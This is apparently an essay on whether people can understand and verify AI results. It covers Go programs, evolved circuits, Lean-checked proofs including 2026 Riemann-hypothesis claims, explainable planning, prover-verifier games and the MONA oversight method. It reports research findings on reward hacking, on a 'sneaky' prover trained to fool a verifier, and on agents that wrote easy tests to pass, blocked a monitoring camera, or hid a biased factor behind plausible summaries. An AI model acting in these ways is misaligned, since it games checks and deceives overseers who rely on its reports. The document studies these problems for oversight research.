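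The researchers also identified the move in each game that first produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. This move should come later as the database grows, and until 2016 it generally did. Then players began to depart from known sequences earlier.

Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, controlling for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by about 1.11, which nearly closed the gap.

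Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, and the researchers tested this in several ways:

- They removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 per cent of the total. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence with no precedent, yet these moves had improved too.
- They looked at players' replies immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices. These had also improved.
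- They added 600,000 moves from a program's games to the database, as if they had come before 2016, so that novelties copied from those games would no longer count as new. Players were still leaving known paths earlier.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings, but a player can also memorise a sequence for one corner and use it in a new whole-board position. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that professionals' moves have matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017, so some copying seems likely.

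Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo shows how a player can combine memorized AI moves with his own judgment. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he opened the second game with a corner sequence from the AI era, which he followed for more than 50 moves without a mistake. He had planned to avoid fighting, but at move 102 he cut a large group of KataGo's stones in two, although fighting lowered his chances by KataGo's calculations. He won the game. He could have played the corner sequence from memory, but memory hardly explains his decision to cut.

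### Seeing the moves and seeing the alternatives

AlphaGo's games showed players the moves it played but not the alternatives it had evaluated. With the free program Leela Zero, available from October 2017, a player could enter any position, see the program's estimate of who was winning, and follow its replies to moves it had rejected.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analyzed 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals. Their play barely improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It improved clearly after Leela Zero came out, but mostly in the first 50 moves. There was no such gain in the middle of the game, where players fight over groups of stones and positions rarely repeat.

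Professionals who couldn't use the programs because of military service didn't improve. This makes it less likely that standards were rising for some unrelated reason, though soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

The researchers conclude that players need to see a program's reasoning as well as its actions. But Leela Zero's output didn't include reasons in the ordinary sense. A player could see that a move reduced White's chances from 52 to 47 per cent, and see Black's best reply, but still had to work out what was wrong with the move. Players could also use Leela Zero to analyse their own games as often as they liked, whereas they had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games to study. More practice and faster feedback might explain much of the improvement.

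*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) also compared professionals' moves with a program's. According to a review, *Computers and chess masters*, the study found a gain of more than half a percentage point within a year, which levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

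### What professionals still can't explain

Human play stopped improving while players were still much weaker than the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human has reached a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Part of that gap exists because the program can calculate more variations, so people couldn't close it just by learning new ideas.

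In *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, the journalist Michelle Kim reports that even top players don't understand all of the Go programs' moves and haven't been able to deduce the general principles behind them. One leading professional told her that learning from AI involves developing a gut feeling more than reasoning through each move.

Players still win games with that intuition. Shin Jin-seo won his match with a two-stone handicap. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, told The Korea Times (*Humans strike back*, 2026) that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult.

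Dharna and colleagues point out that some game-playing models now explain their choices in English, so programs may soon offer more than moves and percentages. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a language model's fluent explanation may not be the real basis for its conclusion. Giving one group of players the moves with the commentary and another the moves alone would show, by Michie's standard, whether such explanations help. But a false explanation could pass this test if it happened to lead players to good moves. For example, the school method of addition that Claude described would help a child who couldn't add, even though Claude hadn't used it.

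## Designs and proofs that work before anyone understands them

An engineer can measure what a circuit does without knowing why it does it, and a computer can check a mathematical proof that no person has read. Machines have produced such circuits and proofs, and in one case people have had about thirty years to work out the reasons.

### A circuit that depended on its own chip

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Its output should settle at one voltage when the input switched on and off 1,000 times a second, and at another when the input switched 10,000 times a second. He used a chip that a computer can rewire by sending it a string of ones and zeros, and he allowed the circuit 100 of the chip's cells. The task would have been easy with a clock, the steady pulse that most digital circuits use to measure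 time, but he didn't give the circuit one.

The search imitated evolution. The computer made 50 random strings, loaded each onto the real chip, fed it both tones, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. It then made 50 new strings, mostly from the best scorers, by mixing pairs of strings and flipping a few digits at random. After a few thousand rounds, the circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

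Thompson (1996), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, then held cells at a constant value to find out which ones mattered. Most made no difference, but a few mattered even though no wiring led from them to the output, so they must have affected it in some other way, perhaps through the power supply. It also wasn't obvious how a few dozen cells could time the slower tone, which takes a thousandth of a second to repeat, when a signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second.

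Engineers usually treat each cell as an ideal switch and ignore stray effects like these. A search run on simulated ideal switches couldn't have found Thompson's circuit, because the simulation would have left out the effects the circuit relied on.

The circuit would have made a poor product because it worked less well in another corner of the same chip and became unreliable outside a range of about ten degrees around the temperatures at which it had evolved. Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had years to study the working circuit and traced much of what happened inside it, but they could not account for every physical effect it used.

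### Chips and detectors designed in simulation

Later design programs have mostly searched in simulation, which is faster. Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024, *Nature Communications*) designed the metal structures that guide high-frequency radio signals around a wireless chip. A human designer normally starts from a familiar shape, such as a coil or a straight line, and adjusts its size. The researchers instead divided the surface into small squares and had a program choose which ones to cover with metal. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows 2²⁵⁶ patterns, about 10⁷⁷.

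Calculating how radio waves behave in a pattern is far too slow for testing many patterns. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on patterns whose behaviour they had already calculated, until it could predict the behaviour of new ones almost instantly. A search program then used these predictions to look for a pattern that met the engineers' specification. It could produce a design in minutes, where an expert might need days or weeks. The researchers built some of the circuits and measured them.

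The finished patterns look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton engineer who led the work, said that people can't really understand them, and that human designers still have to correct the program's mistakes. The physics is well understood, since the equations for radio waves date from the nineteenth century and a computer can calculate the current at every point. But nobody has a short reason why a particular square should have metal on it. There may not be one, if thousands of other patterns would have worked about as well.

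Gravitational-wave detectors are a more encouraging case for human understanding. They send laser light down long arms and measure tiny changes in the arms' lengths as ripples in space pass through. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes a program that searches for the layout of lasers, mirrors and other parts with the least noise for a given kind of signal. The program starts with a large grid of parts at random settings. It then repeatedly simulates the result and adjusts all the settings to reduce the noise, using the same kind of calculation that trained the stock-ordering networks. The program repeats this process from many random starting points, and the researchers then simplify the best results.

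In simulation, some of the designs beat a planned next-generation detector under similar practical limits. For certain signals, they could survey up to about 50 times the volume of space. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, they could detect those events up to about 3.7 times as far away.

Rana Adhikari, who helped build the existing detectors, later said that the program's first designs were an incomprehensible mess. After the team tidied them up, he and his colleagues spent months studying one that sent the light round an extra ring several kilometres long. They eventually recognised it as a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades before but nobody had tried. Like Libratus's overbets in poker, the design applied a known principle where experts hadn't thought to use it. The team published 50 designs, many still without such an explanation, for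 other physicists to study.

Nobody has built one of these detectors, which matters because a search will use any feature of its test that raises the score, whether or not the feature is real. Thompson's circuit exploited stray effects in a real chip, so it did tell the tones apart. A program that exploits a flaw in a simulator achieves nothing outside the simulator. Dharna and colleagues call this reward hacking. They separate cases where the score rewards the wrong thing from cases where the score is reasonable but a glitch in the environment lets the system skip the challenge. When people can't explain why a design works, they also find it harder to tell, before building it, whether it is a discovery or the result of a glitch.

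### Why a list of surprises has no denominator

*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 accounts from many branches of machine learning, including experts' memories of AlphaGo and Diplodocus. It also covers programs that cheated on their tests and an algorithm that proposed quantum optics experiments that physicists first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. Dharna and colleagues conclude that searching for a high score produces both the breakthroughs and the cheating.

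That pattern seems well supported, because it recurs in systems with very different designs. But the collection can't show how often a capable system does something experts fail to understand, because people don't submit accounts of systems that did what the textbook advises. The 26 accounts could have come from 100 projects, which would make surprises common, or from a million, which would make them extremely rare.

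Surprise is also a poor measure of opacity. LOLA's researchers were surprised when their programs discovered tit-for-tat because a machine had reached the textbook answer by itself. People already understood that strategy, so the example is evidence against unintelligible plans.

Estimating how often people can understand an AI system's results would require choosing the tasks in advance, running the system on all of them, and asking experts to sort every result by whether they understand it. In mathematics, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes an attempt at the first step, a fixed set of unsolved problems meant to give AI successes "something of a 'denominator'". This would show how often AI systems solve such problems, but learning how often people can follow the solutions would take a further study.

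### How a computer confirms a proof

Mathematics has the strictest test, because a proof's conclusion either follows from its starting assumptions or doesn't. But written proofs skip steps that the author expects readers to fill in, and readers can miss a mistake. Lean, a proof-checking program, requires the author to supply every step. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules.

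Suppose someone wants to prove that two even numbers always have an even sum. Lean needs a definition first: a number is even if it equals twice some whole number. The proof then takes the two numbers, a and b, and rewrites their sum:

a = 2k and b = 2m

a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m)

The kernel accepts the last step because an earlier theorem about multiplication permits it. If the author had written 2(k + m + 1) instead, no rule would permit the step and the kernel would reject the proof. Once the kernel has accepted the proof, later proofs can use the new theorem as a single step. The kernel checks two lines or millions in the same way, and the check doesn't depend on what the theorem is for.

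Three things can still go wrong. The author might have defined "even" as "divisible by four", so the proof would pass but prove a different statement. The author might have added an assumption, such as the statement to be proved. Or the kernel might contain a bug. If the bug allowed a proof of even one contradiction, ordinary logic could then be used to prove any statement.

People guard against kernel bugs by using several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Even so, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof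 it had been asked for. Breitner, who develops Lean, had not seen an AI system try this without being told to. He wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

Mathematicians wanted this sort of help before AI systems could prove much. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate and clarify a complicated new proof. People, too, can produce arguments they aren't sure they fully understand.

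### What AI laboratories proved in 2026

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the geometry conjecture that Barak later cited as evidence of long-term planning. Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. They could hardly have done that without understanding the argument.

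The written proof took 18 pages. Epoch AI notes that it grew to 1.2 million lines when others translated it into Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated. The length of a Lean file is therefore a poor measure of how hard the ideas are.

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI published in August, presents results on problems such as how densely spheres can pack in many dimensions. The company's model produced the arguments and translated all ten into Lean, and people helped prepare the written versions. Quartz (2026) reports that none of the Lean files contained the placeholder "sorry", which marks an unproved step. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

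A month later OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluids can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving the problem. The model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Two mathematicians working on the same problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which the company denied. Buckmaster held back a related result of his because Lean hadn't finished checking it, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

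### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an evaluation in which it gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, these were the results OpenAI judged significant enough to publish, and the average one took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

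Lean had checked only some of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. If each group has one main result, about 156 of the 372 main results were checked by machine. Techno-Science adds that even a formal check doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited its own audit with finding the error, but a later report credited outside experts.

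Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it counts only mistakes found by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He worried mainly about the proofs that Lean hadn't checked. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), published nearly eight weeks after the release, still gave the checked share as about 42 per cent. Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve.

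Few people could assess even a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who uses Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal check.

Many of the manuscripts were also hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems on the list but couldn't make sense of the solution. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was kinder, and noted that the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better.

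A manuscript may be unreadable even though its main idea is easy to understand. The best evidence is the most famous result in the October release, which concerns the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture says that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), apart from some well-understood ones, have a "real part" of exactly 1/2. If true, it would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out. OpenAI's model produced a claimed proof of a weaker result, that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8. A second manuscript, which people had edited to make it easier to read, proved a still weaker limit of 11/12.

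Number theorists had long expected a proof to need new concepts, so those who worked through the argument were surprised to find that it connected familiar ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the model had used, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Dunn believed by 22 October that the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it.

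A proof made of known ideas fits the expectation that experts will be able to follow what machines find. Before the autumn's results, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had argued in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that AI agents can combine familiar ideas and explore a field's existing possibilities, but can't yet transform the field with previously inconceivable ideas. If that stayed true, a patient expert could always recognise the ideas that make up a machine's result. But the experts who worked through this proof had invented some of its methods, and they chose to study it because the result was so important. Hundreds of less important results may never be studied by such experts.

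### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no readable paper.

The next day, in Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library of theorems, certified that the proof was correct. They had dealt with each of the ways a Lean proof can mislead:

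- Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
- Dozens of people had processed the files on their own computers and got the same result.
- Several checkers, including con-leche, had accepted every step.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland checked the main theorems himself and found that they relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the Riemann hypothesis is almost certainly true. If it is, the October claim about 7/8 is also true, because zeros with real part 1/2 can't be above 7/8, but this doesn't show that the October argument was valid.

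*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." In early December, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge chose the general approach and steered Claude towards a simpler problem he already understood, but Claude then supplied key steps in mathematics he hadn't mastered. He admitted that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

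He could still describe the strategy. Decades ago, the mathematician Stepanov found an argument that settles a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, using a tool that isn't available for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude replaced that tool with a long chain of operations that number theorists call theta lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces a passage in which Alpöge says Claude suggested using a chain of length √X for a calculation covering numbers up to X, which means a thousand links for numbers up to a million. An expert can therefore understand roughly how the proof works, much as the pump company's clerk understands "top up to the target", without being able to say why the details work.

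It is too early to call the proof opaque. Mathematicians had had it for only a few weeks when *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) appeared, whereas Go players took years to get used to AlphaGo's moves. According to the article, Alpöge said the proof would fill 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical writing, which would take 12 years to read at 20 pages a day and 250 days a year. But he also said he would bet that most of it was unnecessary, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had published a draft guide to its methods within two days.

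Some people doubt that it should be called a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Lean only checks whether a proof is correct, which doesn't require anyone to follow it. For centuries mathematicians had little reason to separate checking a proof from following it, because they could only check a proof by following it. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his profession to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for "proof digestion", which means explaining a result and finding the right proof for it.

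Some results have also not yet been formally checked. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper with a stronger result on the Navier–Stokes problem. Hindustan Times noted shortly afterwards that the proof depended on a numerical certificate that the two had not yet released.

### When there is only one trial

If a planner designed an odd-looking impeller (the spinning part that pushes the water) for the pump company, engineers could fit it to a pump and measure the flow. If it wrote software for the production line, a formal proof could confirm that the software never assigns two jobs to one machine at once. The managers could use both without understanding them, as long as the measurements and the proof covered what the managers cared about.

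A business strategy is much harder to find this way. Thompson's search tested 50 circuits in each of several thousand rounds, or well over 100,000 trials on a real chip. If each trial of a company's strategy took three months, 100,000 trials would take 25,000 years. The planner would have to practise in a simulation, as the detector program did, with the same risk that it would exploit a flaw in the simulation.

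Yudkowsky made a similar distinction after the Riemann proof. He expected the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which alarmed him because he thought that included improving AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both views leave open how well a machine would make long plans whose results nobody can measure until years later.

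When a plan does allow trials, they test it only under the conditions that occurred during them. Thompson's circuit passed every test at the temperatures of his laboratory. Suppose the pump company follows a plan it doesn't understand for 50 weeks without a disaster. A plan with a 6 per cent chance of causing a disaster each week, independently of the other weeks, would do that about one time in 22. So a year of good results rules out frequent disasters but not rare ones. A single success rules out even less, since a plan that fails half the time has an even chance of passing its first trial.

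An explanation can make up for missing trials. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can predict how a heavier lorry will affect it without sending one across. If Thompson had known which stray effects his circuit used, he might have predicted that it would fail on a warm day. An explanation would be worth most to managers when a plan allows only one trial and a failure would be permanent, because they can't learn about such dangers from experience.

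They may also have less time than the mathematicians. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis will still be useful to understand in ten years, but by then the company's suppliers, customers and prices will have changed, and an explanation of this year's plan might no longer help anyone run the factory.

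## What it costs to make plans people can follow

If the planner produced only plans the pump company's managers could follow, they wouldn't have to wait for an explanation. But the planner would have to give up any better plan they couldn't follow. Nobody knows how much worse a superintelligent planner's plans would be under this restriction. Researchers have measured the loss in performance for simple robots and for language models doing school arithmetic.

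### Putting a price on surprise

A planner normally looks for the cheapest plan. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, had it look for the lowest total of two things:

total = cost of the plan + α × distance from the plan people expect

The number α sets how much the planner will pay to avoid surprising people. Suppose the pump company's cheapest plan costs 100,000 dollars a month and contains 30 orders that would puzzle the managers, while another costs 104,000 dollars and contains five. If α is 100 dollars per puzzling order, the totals are 103,000 and 104,500 dollars, so the planner picks the cheaper plan. If α is 200 dollars, the totals are 106,000 and 105,000, and it picks the clearer one.

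To use the formula, the planner has to know what will puzzle people. Zhang and colleagues assumed that people make sense of a plan by linking each action to a task. In their example, a rover collects boxes, stores them and makes observations. An onlooker labels each action with whichever of these tasks it seems to serve, and gives no label if the rover drives to a square and then straight back for no apparent reason. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. A program learns from examples how people label plans, so the planner can estimate the explicability of a new plan without asking anyone.

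The researchers tried this on a robot that built towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked just like the light ones. The least-effort plan might therefore include extra moves that seemed pointless. Thirteen people watched videos of the robot building eight towers, following the least-effort plan in one video and a clearer plan in the other. They could link 77.8 per cent of the actions in the least-effort plans to the task, compared with 97.3 per cent in the clearer ones. They rated the least-effort plans 6.92 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the clearer ones 9.65. The researchers had chosen towers for which the least-effort plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would probably be smaller for randomly chosen towers.

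The figures for plan length come from a separate simulation of the rover, in which a fixed rule replaced the human onlookers. Making the plans more predictable lengthened them from an average of 23.1 steps to 24.6, an increase of about 6.5 per cent, although the paper's text gives about 10 per cent.

Both figures are low, but the rover looked strange only because it had errands the onlooker didn't know about. A planner whose advantage comes from ideas people lack would have to give up much more to match their expectations. Before 2004, for example, a planner trying not to surprise inventory theorists would have rejected the constant order even where it was cheaper.

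Explaining a plan can also take less effort than changing it. The explanation "That block is heavy" would have made the robot's most efficient plan understandable without any extra lifting. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that a robot needs to explain itself when it can't find a plan that is both clear and efficient.

### Questions a planner should be able to answer

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, list six questions that people might ask a planner:

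- Why did you do that?
- Why didn't you do what I would have done?
- Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do you need a new plan now?
- Why don't you need a new plan now?

A useful answer tells the questioner something they don't already know. "It got me closer to the goal" isn't useful, because it applies to every step. Fox and colleagues give the example of a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure.

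The planner can answer a question about an alternative by working out the best plan that uses it. If a manager asks why the company shouldn't do without the shed, the planner can find the best plan without it and report that the four sites would need 103 spare motors instead of 51. The planner has to keep the manager's suggestion in place throughout this calculation. Otherwise, the best plan might undo it, for example by leasing the shed a day later.

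Explaining why something can't be done is much harder. The evidence may be a search through every possible plan, which Fox and colleagues call extremely challenging to turn into a short argument. The longest chess wins present the same difficulty.

A planner can compare its plan with alternatives even if the plan has no short explanation. Managers could suggest a thousand changes, learn from the planner that each would raise costs, and still not know why the plan works.

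Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, describes how a readable model helped people catch a dangerous mistake. Researchers trained the model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It added or subtracted an amount of risk for each fact about a patient, such as age, and for some pairs of facts. Doctors could inspect each effect as a graph, and one graph showed that asthma *lowered* the predicted risk of death. The researchers concluded that patients with asthma tended to get fast, aggressive treatment for lung problems. The model was accurate on its test data, but it could have badly underestimated the danger to an asthma patient who hadn't had that treatment. A doctor could correct the model by setting the effect of asthma to zero.

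Models of this kind can be readable and still about as accurate as neural networks when they use a moderate number of facts that people understand. The pneumonia model had 56 separate effects. Weld warns that a model with too many effects would overwhelm its readers, and a planner for a whole company might need thousands.

### Solutions written for a weaker reader

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. The model wrote out its working before each answer, but training rewarded only the answer. The model learned to solve more problems, but its solutions grew longer as it worked each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible.

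OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports an experiment in which people had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones.

To keep the solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues had two models play a game. The smaller one, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger one, the prover, earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted when it played a sneaky one. Each round, the verifier trained on the prover's sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so it became harder to fool. Unlike the judge of a debate between AI systems, the verifier saw only one solution at a time.

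In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that five times nine is 36. By the third round, it multiplied correctly but made Shawna five times as old as Aliya, which gave her father an age of 75. A hurried reader is more likely to miss the later mistake.

By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those from before the game. But the prover's accuracy had improved only half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracy as 60 per cent after the game and 80 per cent after training for correct answers alone. Together, these figures imply that the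 model started at about 40 per cent.

Half the improvement is a lot to give up to make school arithmetic readable. But the researchers tested only one set of problems, and thought they might have overestimated the loss by making the model solve and explain each problem in the same text.

Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier could check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of the test problems right, and the translator's versions got 56.9 per cent, a difference of about one question in 1,024. Their own version of the original method got 22.3 per cent. They noticed that the translations became shorter and more structured during training, but they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

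A translation can also change the reasons while keeping the answer. Kim and Lee call a translator *faithful* if its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8 per cent of the time. The translator's version may be a sound justification that doesn't describe how the solver reached the answer, like Claude's account of carrying the one. Kirchner and colleagues also aimed only for solutions that a reader can verify, however the model reached them.

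The size of the verifier also mattered. The game worked well when the verifier's initial training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. When it used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but still hard to read. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped, but they also suspected that a verifier can be too weak to check a solution at all. People might likewise be unable to check a superintelligent planner's plans.

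The method also needs problems with known answers, at least during training. The researchers hoped that after a model trained on such problems, its output might stay readable on others, but they didn't test this. The pump company could collect many solved arithmetic problems, but it has no list of correct ten-year strategies to train a model on.

### Rewarding only the steps an overseer approves

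A group at Google DeepMind proposed to stop a system from learning strategies its overseer doesn't understand, instead of making those strategies readable afterwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed the quantity that each step tries to maximise:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

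The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. If the pump company's planner proposed ordering more of a plentiful part, the overseer would have to judge beforehand whether that was sensible. The planner would get no extra reward if the order later turned out to be brilliant, so training would not encourage it to choose steps whose benefits the overseer couldn't foresee.

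The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three tests.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote easy tests and programs that passed them but did the job badly | Scored lower by its own tests but higher by independent ones |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | Let nationality affect its decisions | Ignored nationality |
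| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Blocked the camera's view and pushed in two blocks | Pushed in one block |

In the loan test, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A system that ignored nationality was therefore bound to score lower, and MONA did about as well as any such system could.

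MONA scored lower in these tests because it prevented behaviour that nobody wanted, and its programs were actually better. In other tasks, agents trained with MONA would also miss good strategies. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way, because even experts didn't see its value in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm, but they wanted to study the trade-off before much more capable systems arrived.

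To help the overseer judge each step, the planner could explain it first, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the scoring could involve prediction markets or even whole research projects. With a good explanation, an overseer might have approved a constant order long before 2004. But the planner would then also benefit from persuasive but wrong explanations, and MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. Weld cites research showing that people think a claim is more likely to be true once someone has explained it, and that they prefer a simple explanation even when a more complicated one is more probable.

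It also matters that the overseer doesn't score a step by its results. In one version of the loan test, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the job and used the outcome as the approval score. Nationality soon affected the decisions again. A company whose managers approve whatever has raised profits could have the same problem.

In the camera test, the researchers tried settings between the two methods by varying how many steps ahead the system was trained to look. When the overseer's estimates were poor, looking only one step ahead was often not enough to finish the task. Looking a little further ahead restored good performance, but looking further still brought back the trick with the camera.

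### Whether written reasoning stays readable

A model's written reasoning can be readable without being *faithful*, that is, without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In the loan test, the model trained in the ordinary way wrote summaries that looked like normal credit assessments. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its decisions became much less accurate. The decisions had depended on nationality, but a loan officer could have read every summary without learning that.

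One way to test faithfulness is to remove a step from a model's reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the step may be decoration. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports such tests on 16 leading models, using tasks such as judging the mood of a sentence and solving arithmetic problems. Most of the models' reasoning was largely decorative. OpenAI's o4-mini was the clearest exception, with 74 to 88 per cent of its steps necessary on five of the six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. A single step was almost never enough to produce the answer by itself.

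The paper attributes the difference to reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train o4-mini, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, another model whose steps mattered. The paper's evidence for the comparison is weaker. It counts Grok-4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, among the models whose reasoning wasn't trained this way, but xAI hasn't said how it trained Grok-4. The paper classified Grok-4 by its behaviour, so it can't also use Grok-4 as evidence that the training explains the behaviour.

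Even if reinforcement learning makes a model depend more on its written steps, people may find those steps harder to read. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover only for correct answers, and its working became unintelligible.

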